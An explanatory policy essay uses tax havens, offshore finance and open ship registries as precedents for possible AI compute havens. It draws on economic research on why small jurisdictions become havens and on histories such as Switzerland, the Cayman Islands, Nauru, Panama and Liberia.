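# Tax havens, flags of convenience and offshore finance as precedents for AI compute havens

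## What do tax havens, flags of convenience and AI compute havens have in common?

A haven is a country, or a self-governing territory such as Bermuda, that attracts foreign business by offering lighter rules, lower taxes or more secrecy than the business would get at home. The best-known havens specialise in company taxation, private wealth and ship registration. Since about 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether AI could lead to another kind. If large economies put strict safety rules on the most capable AI systems, a country outside those rules might earn money by hosting computers for developers who want to avoid them. The older havens are a useful source of evidence because governments have spent decades trying to restrict them.

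### What the older havens sell

The economists Dharmapala and Hines define tax havens as places with very low tax rates and other tax features meant to attract foreign investors. Dharmapala (2019), in *Do Multinational Firms use Tax Havens to the Detriment of Other Countries?*, counts about 40 of them, mostly small countries and territories. Companies use them to get a lower tax rate. *The missing profits of nations* (2018), a column by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman reposted on Credit Writedowns, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, booked $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016. Alphabet had almost no workers or tangible assets there, and the corporate tax rate was zero.

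Offshore finance, meaning banking, company and trust services that a place supplies mainly to people who live elsewhere, is a related trade, but its private customers are buying secrecy. A rich person can put money into a trust (an arrangement in which one party holds assets for another's benefit) in the Cayman Islands, and the tax office at home may never learn of it. According to *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024), the haven charges $500 to register a trust and another $500 every year. These fees are small, but the offshore sector supplied 33% of the territory's tax revenue in 2020.

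Dharmapala warns against conflating companies' use of tax havens with individuals' use. Companies' use is generally lawful and public, while individuals' use is typically unlawful and depends on secrecy. Measures that defeat secrecy, such as making banks report foreigners' accounts, therefore do much less to stop companies from using low tax rates that anyone can look up.

In shipping, the product is nationality, which a ship acquires by registering with a state, known as its flag state. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, explains that each state sets its own conditions for granting its flag and must then exercise effective control over the ships that fly it. Closed registries accept only ships tied to the country through their owners or crew, while open registries accept foreign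 owners. Critics call the flag of an open registry a flag of convenience. *Flags of Convenience*, a page by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), says that shipowners who use these flags get cheap registration and low or no taxes. They also choose which government will enforce safety and labour rules on them. In a recent case, the Gambia's register went from no tankers in 2023 to more than 35 soon afterwards, and the ITF added the country to its list of flags of convenience, which now has 48 countries.

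A tax haven needs more than low taxes. Laffitte, who traced the legal history of 48 tax havens, found that each had to pass laws creating something to sell, such as banking secrecy or a tax-exempt trust. He calls these laws "legal technologies", and havens have sometimes copied them from one another word for word. An open ship registry likewise depends on a statute that lets foreign owners register their ships. In all these trades, the product is a law that costs little to write and that customers can use without visiting.

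### Moving the papers and moving the activity

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or only its legal home, to a place with lighter rules. Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats it as one move in a game between governments and technology companies. A government decides whether to regulate what the companies do on its territory. The companies then adapt their products or try to escape the rules through arbitrage. The government can tolerate some escape or extend its rules across borders. The game may end in no regulation, compliance, successful evasion, or a company leaving the country.

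Relocation can be legal or physical. In legal relocation, only the legal home changes. A company sets up a subsidiary in Bermuda, or a shipowner switches to a new registry, while the staff, customers and ship carry on as before. In physical relocation, the activity itself moves, as when a manufacturer closes a factory in one country and opens one in another, or a technology company builds its next data centre abroad.

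Tax havens depend mostly on legal relocation. Dharmapala estimates that in 2016 they had roughly 5% to 15% of American multinationals' real foreign activity, measured by employees, plant and research spending, among other things, but nearly half of the net income reported by those companies' foreign affiliates. He explains that the second number is too high, because the official statistics credit a holding company with a share of the income of the affiliates it owns, but the gap is still large. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) compared profits with wages. Foreign firms in havens were far more profitable, relative to their wage bills, than local firms, and almost none of the difference came from better machinery. "Machines don't move to low-tax places; paper profits do," they concluded. In the published version of the study, Tørsløv and colleagues estimate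 that multinationals shift 36% of their profits to havens.

Legal relocation means paying lawyers and accountants and working under an unfamiliar legal system. Dharmapala notes that in some widely used datasets, most multinationals have no haven affiliate. Even so, legal relocation is far cheaper and easier than moving a factory.

### Compute, and what an AI compute haven would be

Compute is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means giving it a request and getting an answer. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judge that running models already takes up most AI compute,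 because popular systems serve so many people. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. Most developers cannot afford the data centres this requires, so they rent from cloud companies.

Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, which a seller can refuse to supply, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are intangible and easy to copy. This difference matters for any comparison with older havens.

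An AI compute haven would be a jurisdiction that hosts large-scale AI computing but declines to apply the safety rules other countries have adopted. These rules would mostly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They might require a developer to notify the government and assess the risks before a large training run, to report how it uses its data centres, and to pass safety tests before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes measures of this sort and uses the phrase "compute haven", by analogy with tax havens, for a state that would set itself up to undercut them.

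An AI compute haven could do business in two ways. It could host a training run that would need approval elsewhere. The developer might stay for only a few months, then take the finished model and sell access to it from another country. Or the haven could host a model that other governments had refused to allow on the market, and serve users abroad over the internet.

Both kinds involve physically moving the computing to the haven, though a developer need not build anything there if the haven already has spare capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that cloud companies and developers might respond to regulation by relocating their businesses, or simply by sending their workloads to places with lower standards. Taxes could have the same effect as safety rules. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a tax on data centres in one jurisdiction may only lead mobile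 firms to train and run their models elsewhere.

Moving offshore is legally more complicated for AI than for tax. A country can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a data centre's operator is not always headquartered in the country where the building stands. The operator's home state, where it has its headquarters and main legal presence, can then use the company as a "hook" to claim jurisdiction over a facility abroad. A tax planner can lower a company's tax bill without relocating any staff, but a developer that wants to escape a rule on AI training may have to move its computing and, if the home state applies the rule to its companies wherever they operate, its headquarters too.

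### Why the idea worries people

Any agreement that binds only some states leaves room for a haven among the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, illustrates the difficulty. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council, but the treaty is supposed to assure them that nobody else is advancing AI, including states that never joined. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for states to cooperate on AI rules, and finds a strong case for cooperating to oversee compute providers.

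Opponents of regulation use the same worry for the opposite purpose. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning critically, as an example of a wider argument for giving up safety measures to stay competitive. A developer has an interest in governments believing this prediction, whether or not the company would ever move, so the prediction alone is weak evidence.

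Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, made one of the fullest comparisons with older havens in *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), using money laundering as his model. He wrote that a trust in Liechtenstein can own a shell company in Jersey, which controls more shells in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a flat in Miami. The oligarch behind them stays beyond the reach of the authorities in all of those places. Nussbaum expected a similar "offshoring" of AI. In his example, a firm wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with machine-written misinformation, which the law at home may forbid. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from an Irish firm, using training data from a country with weak privacy law, in a data centre it leases in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

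Nussbaum supported this with the example of flags of convenience. Ships are huge and easy to track, he argued, yet their owners have built a worldwide system of regulatory arbitrage, so digital goods should be harder to control. He thought governments would have to enlist large technology companies as enforcers, much as they have enlisted banks against money laundering. They would also need whistleblowers and journalists, he thought, and even then "it may not work very well".

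The argument from ships is weaker than it looks because a flag matters so much only for a vessel that spends its working life on the high seas, outside any country's territory. A data centre is always in some country and stays subject to the law there even if its ownership changes on paper. Most of the links in Nussbaum's chain are familiar forms of legal relocation, but the Brazilian data centre is a physical site, and the scheme fails if Brazil enforces its own rules. His example also concerns the misuse of a model that a small firm could license. He granted that the most effective systems were then large, expensive and held by companies with much to lose, and he based his forecast on models becoming smaller and spreading. He may be right about misuse, but his argument is much less relevant to frontier training.

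Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University in March 2026, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. A developer that finds safety audits too burdensome, he writes, might move its work to a jurisdiction with fewer restrictions, and avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, so he proposes that countries recognise one another's core safety standards and admit to their markets only developers with "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested their models. This condition would apply wherever the developer had done the computing. However, Marwala names no developer that has moved, and in Nussbaum's one example of a company reacting to regulators, OpenAI temporarily withdrew ChatGPT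 from the Italian market rather than relocating.

Some people welcome the prospect of AI havens. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a July 2025 opinion piece from Human Progress, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. Much of its praise is for their low taxes and easy company formation, which havens have long offered other businesses. Estonia could not offer an escape from the European Union's AI law because it is a member state.

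Belfield reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Nussbaum. He argues that states that had regulated frontier AI would not tolerate a compute haven and would have no reason to sell it the advanced chips, which only a handful of countries can make. Belfield has the largest training runs in mind, so the two disagree less than they seem to. But his argument assumes that the regulating states would act together, and the history of the older havens gives some reason to doubt that. Dharmapala holds that high-tax countries have long had laws available to limit multinationals' use of havens, for instance by taxing certain income of their own companies' haven subsidiaries, but have chosen not to use them fully.

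The older havens offer lessons about what kind of pressure has worked, on whom, and which places become havens in the first place. Most tax havens are small places with little industry of their own to lose, but ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) describes the president of a much larger country promising a home free of AI regulation. Belfield estimates that a new generation of frontier models arrives every year or two, so a remedy that took thirty years to work on bank secrecy would come far too late for AI. These lessons apply only if AI is similar enough to what the older havens sell, which depends on whether a developer's position is closer to that of a shipowner changing flags or a manufacturer moving a factory.

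## Why do some small jurisdictions become havens?

Most tax havens are very small. In 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, named 35 tax havens that would not cooperate with it. *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2006) reports that their average population was 284,000 and that only Liberia and Panama had more than a million people. The 35 made up over 15% of the world's countries but held 0.15% of its population. But most small jurisdictions are not havens. *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (Dharmapala, 2023) counts 75 countries and territories with fewer than a million people, of which only 31 are havens.

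### What a small place gives up

Suppose a territory has $100 million of local profits and incomes to tax, and taxes them at 25%. If it cuts the rate to zero to attract foreigners, it gives up $25 million a year. A country with $100 billion to tax would give up $25 billion by making the same cut. Yet both could earn similar offshore fees, because customers are paying for a registration and a set of laws, which are worth no more in a large country than in a small one. If the fees come to $50 million a year, the territory gains $25 million overall, while the large country loses almost $25 billion.

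In general, becoming a haven pays if the fees exceed the tax revenue given up, which is the tax rate multiplied by the domestic tax base. With fees of $50 million and a 25% tax, the break-even base is $200 million. If foreign demand grows until the fees reach $500 million, the break-even base rises to $2 billion, and somewhat larger jurisdictions have a reason to become havens.

In Slemrod and Wilson's formal model of this, havens sell companies help with concealing income. A country that becomes a haven has to swap its best tax system for a worse one, which costs each resident the same amount, *c*, so the total cost, *cL*, grows with the population, *L*. The profit from selling concealment, *π*, is the same for every haven, because banks and law firms in all of them face the same wages and cost of capital, and so expand to the same size. What qualifies a place to sell concealment, they write,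 "is that it is a jurisdiction, not that it is a large jurisdiction". The profit per resident is therefore *π/L*, and countries become havens up to the population at which *π/L* equals *c*.

The result depends on the assumption that hiding income gets harder as a haven handles more of it. Without it, countries of every size would be indifferent between becoming havens and not. The model also implies that the largest havens gain least from being havens and the smallest gain most. Slemrod and Wilson think this may explain why it is fairly easy to close a few havens through international agreements but hard to close many.

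*The Political Geography of Tax H(e)avens and Tax Hells* (Hansen and Kessler, 1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001) argues that differences in size alone could produce havens. In its model, people, rather than paper profits, move between places, and the residents of each place vote on its taxes. If the places are similar in size, their taxes and average incomes converge. If some are very small and others very large, rich households gather in the small ones and keep taxes low, while poor households live in the large ones, where taxes are high. The model fits Monaco, which abolished personal income tax in 1869, better than the Cayman Islands, most of whose customers live elsewhere.

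In the arithmetic above, a haven must cut taxes for everybody. A government could instead keep its ordinary rates for residents and offer special terms only to foreigners, which tax officials call ring-fencing. Larger countries often do this, and the OECD once identified 47 preferential regimes among its own members. But local firms can get the foreigners' rate by investing in their own country through a foreign company, as Laffitte points out. He finds that havens also tax their domestic economies less than other countries do, by about 5 percentage points for individuals and 7 for companies. Being small is therefore an advantage, but it matters less to a country that can keep local taxpayers from using the foreigners' terms.

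Some havens may have started without a plan. Running a personal income tax has high fixed costs, which a very small place may not find worth paying. A corporate tax exists partly to stop people from sheltering their personal income inside a company, so a place without a personal tax has less need of a corporate one. Dharmapala calls such a place an "accidental" corporate haven, and reports that of 19 countries and territories with no corporate income tax between 2004 and 2013, 13 had no personal income tax either. In *Outlaw Heaven*, the political scientist Charles Dainoff instead describes becoming a haven as a conscious development strategy for places that lack natural resources and people but can write laws. Dharmapala's account can explain a zero corporate tax rate, but not bank secrecy laws, which have to be passed deliberately.

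The size argument applies only partly to AI, because a very small island lacks the land and electricity to host much AI computing.

### Why investors want good courts

A haven's customers put their property under a government they cannot vote out. A zero tax rate is worth little to them if the next government may raise it, if an official can demand a bribe to release the money, or if the courts will not enforce a trust deed. Investors who want lax tax rules therefore also want strict rules on property and contracts.

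Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, found that havens tend to be better governed than other countries. They averaged scores for political stability, the rule of law, government effectiveness, control of corruption, and citizens' voice in government into an index with a world mean of about zero. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. Havens are richer than most countries, but they were also better governed than other countries with similar incomes.

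About 15% of countries are havens. For an otherwise typical country of under one million people, the likelihood of being a haven rises from 26% to 61% as governance improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's. This estimate is based on only 56 small countries and territories and is borderline statistically significant. The evidence for a link between governance and being a haven is stronger in the full sample of 208, and the link remains when Africa, the poorest countries or territories outside the United Nations are excluded.

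They also found that, among the better-governed half of 55 countries, each extra percentage point of tax went with about 6% less American investment. Among the other half, the tax rate made no detectable difference. A badly governed country that cut its taxes would therefore attract little investment, which may be why so few try. Dharmapala adds in his later survey that being small can make a country's promise of low taxes more believable. A government that relies on company registration fees has a strong reason to keep those companies, and it has few local voters who want higher corporate taxes.

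None of this proves that good government turns countries into havens. The study compares countries at one point in time. The places it counts as havens had all been havens since at least the early 1980s, but the governance scores begin in 1996, so none of these places has a score from before it became a haven. Offshore business may have paid for the better courts, or a long history of foreign trade may have produced both.

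In an earlier version of the study, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) tried to determine the direction of causality by using the origin of each country's legal system to predict the quality of its government. They concluded that governance influenced haven status. The method works only if legal origins affect haven status only through governance. That is doubtful, because English common law, which many havens inherited, may itself suit tax avoidance. In the published article, they state more cautiously that the relationship between governance and haven status does not show which causes the other.

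### What makes a country take the step

Explaining why some jurisdictions became havens requires knowing when they did. Laffitte went through guidebooks that tax lawyers had written for people who wanted to use havens, and listed the laws that the lawyers considered important. The list covers 141 reforms in the 48 havens, up to the year 2000. The year of a country's first such law counts as the year it became a haven.

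Laffitte traces the demand for havens to modern income taxes, which spread after the First World War, with top rates often above 60% in the 1920s. People who wanted to escape these taxes tended to look for havens nearby. In leaked records of more than 800,000 offshore companies and trusts, Laffitte found that a haven 1% farther from a country had about 1% fewer ownership links with it. Sharing a legal tradition multiplied the links by about four.

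He therefore measured the demand facing each country by its neighbours' taxes. For every country within 2,500 kilometres, he calculated direct taxes (mainly those on income) as a share of the economy, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to countries with more people. A small island near a large, highly taxed country scores high.

This measure can't establish causation on its own, because a new haven might force its neighbours to cut their taxes, or a wave of financial liberalisation might both create havens and change taxes. Laffitte needed tax changes that had nothing to do with havens, so he used an instrument, a variable that affects taxes but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. He predicted each country's taxes from how democratic it was and whether its leader came from the left, the centre or the right, and then recalculated demand from the predicted taxes. A banking law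 on a nearby island, for example, is unlikely to have caused the election of a left-wing government that raises taxes.

With the instrument, an increase in demand of one standard deviation, roughly a typical change, raised a very small country's probability of passing a haven law by 97%, counting later laws in existing havens as well as first laws. The probability stays small even when it nearly doubles, because 141 laws over about 9,600 country-years average no more than 1.5% a year. For first laws alone, the estimated rise is more than 400%, also from a very low base. Laffitte concludes that demand has to grow substantially before it affects a country's decision.

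The effect faded with size, as the theory predicts, and in his main estimate it disappeared beyond about the smallest quarter of countries in the sample. The cut-off is uncertain, ranging from 1,820 square kilometres (about the size of the Comoros) to more than 50,000 (larger than Switzerland) depending on the method and which laws he counted.

### Competition and copying

Demand explains why countries become havens, but in Laffitte's data it does not explain why existing havens keep changing their laws. He examined competition as another explanation. From the 1960s many British colonies in the Caribbean and the Pacific became independent and passed haven laws, which gave the older havens new rivals. Havens that lost business looked for something new to sell. Each new law within 1,000 kilometres reduced the number of companies and trusts registered in a haven by 3.7%. Among havens that never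 became independent, it also raised the yearly probability of passing another law by 1.2 percentage points.

Havens can copy each other's laws quickly because nobody can patent a law. In 1984 the British Virgin Islands created the international business company. One person could be its founder, only shareholder and only director, and the documents that set it up did not name its real owner. It paid no tax if it did no business in the territory. The attorney general drafted the law with three partners from a local law firm, Harneys, and one from the New York firm Shearman & Sterling. By 1994 the islands had registered more than 130,000 of these companies, almost half the world market, and Anguilla and the Bahamas had copied the law almost verbatim. In leaked records, the number of offshore entities in a haven rose by 200% on average in the ten years after it adopted such a law.

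Outside lawyers made the copying easier. Laffitte notes that a small pool of them wrote laws for several governments at the same time. They knew what clients wanted and could tell one government what had worked for another. A small island could produce sophisticated financial law without a large civil service, because the firms that would profit from the law could draft it.

New havens made the market larger rather than simply taking business from the old ones. Swiss records of deposits routed through havens show that places that became havens after 1960 gained steadily, while the older havens kept about 30% of the market.

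Laffitte expects havens to respond to pressure from large countries as they respond to rivals, by inventing new products. When governments began to exchange data on foreigners' bank accounts, some Caribbean havens sold more citizenships. A new citizenship can help a customer conceal which country should receive the data. In Dominica, these sales grew from 12% of government revenue in 2014 to 54% in 2021.

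### What havens gain, and who pays

Becoming a haven appears to raise a country's income substantially. Laffitte compared 15 new havens with countries that never became havens, using a method that allows for other influences on growth. Income per person grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster in the havens over ten years, which left them about 40% richer than they would otherwise have been. In a narrower comparison of nine havens with other countries in their own regions, the difference in growth was 4.1 points a year.

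These figures probably overstate what the residents gained. National income in a haven includes money that belongs to foreigners, and statistics for very small countries are poor. The 15 havens also include Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, whose rapid growth had many causes that a statistical comparison may not fully account for. Still, the share of land in agricultural use fell by 20% over 15 years, which suggests that people were leaving farming for other work.

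Large gains from becoming a haven are puzzling, because other countries should keep becoming havens until there is nothing left to gain. Laffitte suggests that the countries that haven't done so may lack some characteristic that a successful haven needs. Good government is a likely candidate, based on evidence from Dharmapala and Hines.

Laffitte also examined the countries whose taxpayers use the havens. A new haven within 2,500 kilometres had no clear effect on their income per person or total tax revenue, although the revenue estimate is uncertain because taxes in the affected countries were already moving differently. But six years after a first new haven appeared nearby, the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on capital had widened by about 2% of national output. Governments seem to have made up for lost taxes on mobile capital by taxing workers, who find it harder to leave. A haven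 can therefore do damage without reducing total revenue, which makes the net harm hard to measure.

### Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and Nauru

Switzerland had about four million people when it became the leading haven between the world wars, making it much larger than the Caribbean havens. It had a stable government, a sound currency and highly taxed neighbours. In 1932 French police raided the Paris premises of a Basel bank and found the names of prominent French clients who were hiding income from the tax office. French authorities then pressed Swiss banks for information. In 1934 Switzerland passed a banking law that made it a crime for bank staff to reveal clients' affairs. According to Laffitte, who follows the historian Sébastien Guex, one purpose of the law was to keep foreign authorities out.

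Dharmapala cites the historian Christophe Farquet, whose work in Swiss archives traced the growth of deposits in Switzerland after the Second World War mainly to other European countries, which were lifting their capital controls. In 2008 Switzerland still held 34% of the world's offshore financial wealth.

The Cayman Islands fit the size argument much better. In 1960 they had fewer than 10,000 people and no income tax revenue to lose. Jamaica had administered the islands, but when it became independent in 1962, the islanders chose to remain a British territory. They passed laws on banks and trusts a few years later. Customers got English common law, with a final appeal to judges in London, so the islands could rely on Britain's legal reputation. A new country would have needed decades to build one like it.

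Much of the early banking business came from the Eurodollar market, the trade in dollars held by banks outside the United States, which developed in London in the late 1950s. American rules capped the interest banks could pay on deposits at home, and the Bank of England chose not to apply its own controls to foreign-currency deals between foreigners. A bank in London could therefore take and lend dollar deposits under lighter rules than either country imposed on its domestic banking. Britain was acting as a haven, although it was neither small nor lightly taxed, because it could exempt foreigners' dollars without loosening the rules on ordinary British banking.

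American banks opened branches in London to join in. From the late 1960s, many of them also booked this business in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, which were cheaper than London and in nearly the same time zone as New York. The island branches were often little more than a nameplate and a set of accounts, while staff in New York made the decisions.

In 1976 American investigators served a subpoena on the head of a Cayman bank at Miami airport. The Cayman government responded much as Switzerland had, by making it a crime to disclose clients' information. Local lawyers kept adding products. Anthony Travers, a partner at the law firm Maples and Calder, designed laws on investment partnerships in 1991 and mutual funds in 1993. The islands now have about 90,000 people and produce about $87,000 per person.

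Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, shows how the same strategy can go wrong. In the 1970s phosphate mining made its people among the richest in the world. As the phosphate ran out, the government came to rely more on selling licences for banks that needed no staff or office on the island. By the late 1990s about 400 of these banks shared one official mailing address. A senior official at Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion of Russian money had passed through Nauru's banks in 1998.

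Large Western banks began refusing to handle dollar transfers involving Nauru in 1999, and in 2002 the United States moved to cut the island off from the American banking system. Nauru then abolished its shell banks. By that time it had also lost most of its phosphate savings to bad investments. Nauru was small and sovereign and had customers, and it appears on eight of the eleven lists of tax havens that Laffitte compares, as many as Luxembourg. But it did not supervise the banks it licensed, which gave honest customers no reason to choose it and led foreign banks to avoid it. A government can collect fees from shell banks with little effort, but the whole population suffers when foreign banks stop dealing with the island.

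### The larger states behind the havens

Britain could have stopped the Cayman Islands from becoming a tax haven, since it can make laws for its overseas territories, but it had mixed incentives. A territory that supported itself would need less aid, but it might also help British taxpayers escape tax. Dharmapala describes a dispute among historians over what Britain wanted. Vanessa Ogle argues that British officials condoned havens, and sometimes encouraged them, as a way for poor territories to develop. Kristine Sævold, who worked in the archives of the Bank of England and other British institutions, found that officials had no overall plan and improvised their responses to particular territories, which produced an "unstable and inconsistent" position. This was enough for a territory that wanted to become a haven, because it only needed Britain not to object.

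France, by contrast, was reluctant to let its Pacific territory of New Caledonia become a haven, even though the territory had no taxes and so seemed well placed to become one. Laffitte notes that New Caledonia never developed the necessary laws and nobody came to regard it as a haven.

Former British colonies seem more likely than other countries to become havens, but British rule may not be the reason. Laffitte finds that they passed more haven laws after independence than the former colonies of other powers did. The difference was about 0.15 laws per country after ten years, against a sample average of 0.17. Dharmapala is cautious about attributing havens to colonial history. On one widely used measure, about 81% of havens are former colonies of any power, compared with 86% of other countries. About three-fifths of havens are former British colonies, compared with a quarter of other countries.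 But former British colonies usually have common law and often use English, and either could explain the difference without any British plan to create havens.

The two findings are compatible, because independence may have affected when a country passed its haven laws without determining which countries would pass them. Dharmapala also infers that if territories passed more of these laws after the British left, colonial rule may have been holding the territories back. This goes against the idea that havens were a British creation.

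The United States has havens inside its borders. Delaware has about a million people and more registered companies than residents. It does not tax income from trademarks and patents if the company that owns them does nothing else in the state. A retailer in another state can put its trademark in a Delaware subsidiary and pay the subsidiary to use it, which reduces the retailer's taxable profit in its home state.

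South Dakota, which has even fewer people and no income tax, began with credit cards. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota soon removed its cap on interest rates, and Citibank moved its card business there from New York. In 1983 the state also abolished its limit on how long a trust could last, so a family could keep its wealth in one indefinitely. Trust professionals have since helped revise the law repeatedly, and the state's trust companies now manage hundreds of billions of dollars, some of it for foreign families.

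The federal government tolerates this largely because the states make American company and trust law. According to *Hidden Havens*, a study of state and local governments as tax havens, havens within a federation may have much the same economic effects as intense tax competition, though the policy responses differ subtly. Laffitte left Delaware out of his data because its customers have mostly been other Americans, but he says this may be changing.

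### The conditions that recur

Most of these cases involve small size, outside demand, credible law, professional advisers and a tolerant larger state, but these factors are not equally necessary. Switzerland and London became havens without being tiny, because each could offer outsiders special terms while leaving most of its domestic economy alone. Professional advisers matter more to an island with few officials of its own than to a country with an established financial industry. Credible law is harder to do without if a haven wants customers who could go elsewhere. Nauru attracted a great deal of money without it, but mostly from people other banks did not want as customers, and the business collapsed once those banks reacted.

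Larger states have the most influence over the demand for havens and whether they are tolerated. Their taxes and regulations create the demand, and in several cases they could have closed a haven or prevented it from opening. New Caledonia had no taxes but did not become a haven because France would not let it. An independent country is harder to stop because no outside government can veto its laws, so larger states have to put pressure on the banks, companies and customers it depends on.

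## How did open ship registries spread, and what raised their safety standards?

Governments and unions spent decades trying to abolish open ship registries and failed. Port inspectors, insurers and cargo owners later pushed the larger registries to raise their standards, and the registries kept growing. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, gives Liberia 447 million deadweight tons (tons of carrying capacity) at the start of 2026, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million. UNCTAD's latest annual review, summarised in Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026), gives a world total of 2.53 billion. Liberia's share is about 17.7%, Panama's 13.8% and the Marshall Islands' 12.6%.

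Hardly any of these ships belong to people in the three countries, none of which is among the 35 largest shipowning economies. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that 70% of the world's shipping capacity is registered outside the owner's country. For Greek owners, who have the largest fleet, the figure is 88%.

### American owners and the flags of Panama and Liberia

Panama began to accept foreign-owned ships around the end of the First World War and set out the system in a 1925 law. Owners could register at a Panamanian consulate, and Panama did not tax their earnings from international trade. In 1922 an American line moved two passenger ships, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to the Panamanian registry so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners wanted cheaper crews than American law and unions allowed, according to the historian Rodney Carlisle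 (*Sovereignty for Sale*, 1981).

Oil companies brought much more tonnage. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became Exxon, kept a fleet of tankers under the flag of Danzig, a self-governing port on the Baltic. It moved 25 of them to the Panamanian flag in 1935, as the Nazis tightened their hold on Danzig. The Neutrality Act of 1939 barred American ships from carrying supplies to countries at war, so the American government let owners transfer ships to Panama's registry. The ships could then sail to Britain while the United States stayed officially neutral.

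By the late 1940s European shipowners and unions were attacking Panama's registry, and some of its American customers wanted an alternative. Edward Stettinius, the American Secretary of State until 1945, had set up a business to develop Liberia's economy. His associates drafted a maritime law, executives at Standard Oil suggested changes, and Liberia's legislature passed it in December 1948. The law borrowed heavily from American maritime law. An office in New York handled the paperwork, and ships never had to visit Liberia. The first ship to register, in 1949, was the *World Peace*, a tanker belonging to the Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos. By the late 1960s Liberia had overtaken Britain as the largest registry in the world.

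The American government had a military reason to accept open registries. The Navy treated American-owned ships under the Panamanian, Liberian and Honduran flags as being under "effective US control", meaning it expected to be able to requisition them in a war. Defence officials therefore had little interest in helping American unions close the registries.

Liberia's registry has never depended much on the country itself, because private American companies have run it from the United States. It kept working through the civil wars that began in 1989. As the country collapsed, the firm then running the registry started a similar one for the Marshall Islands, giving worried shipowners an alternative. The Marshall Islands had almost no shipping industry, but it could offer a service that customers already trusted because the same people provided it.

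### What owners save and what the state earns

Most of the saving comes from crews, because an open registry lets owners hire seafarers anywhere. In 2011, the US Maritime Administration found that an American-flag ship in foreign trade cost about $20,000 a day to run, against about $7,500 for a comparable foreign-flag ship. Crew costs made up about $13,700 of the daily cost for the American-flag ship and $2,600 for the foreign-flag one. The total difference is roughly $4.6 million a year for each ship, and crews account for almost 90% of it.

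The registering state gets a tiny part of this. Liberia originally charged $1.20 per net ton (a measure of a ship's cargo space) to register and 10 cents per net ton each year after that. The owner of a 10,000-net-ton ship paid $12,000 to register and then $1,000 a year. Fees this low raise much money only if thousands of ships pay them. In 2001 a panel of United Nations experts put the Liberian government's income from the registry at about $18 million a year, a large sum for a government with few other sources of money. The panel also found that Charles Taylor's government had used nearly $1 million from the registry to pay for arms deliveries that broke a UN embargo.

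The older maritime countries responded partly by copying the open registries. Norway opened a second, international registry in 1987, and Denmark followed a year later. Both let owners keep a Scandinavian flag while hiring foreign seafarers at foreign wages. Several European governments also replaced ordinary corporate tax on shipping with a small tax based on a ship's size. Shipowners can now get much of what Liberia offers from a European registry, so open and traditional registries have become more alike.

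### Why attempts to abolish the practice failed

Opponents of open registries wanted international law to require a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, which would have limited each state's freedom to set its own conditions for registering ships. In 1956 the International Law Commission, which drafts treaties for the United Nations, proposed that other countries could refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the requirement but dropped this penalty and left the term undefined. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats that "there must exist a genuine link", again without defining it. A country that suspects a flag state of neglecting its duties may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate the matter.

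The International Court of Justice also sided with the registries. In 1959 the members of what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO) had to choose a safety committee that included the eight largest shipowning nations. They passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, arguing that the ships really belonged to foreigners. The court ruled in 1960 that the ranking had to be based on registered tonnage.

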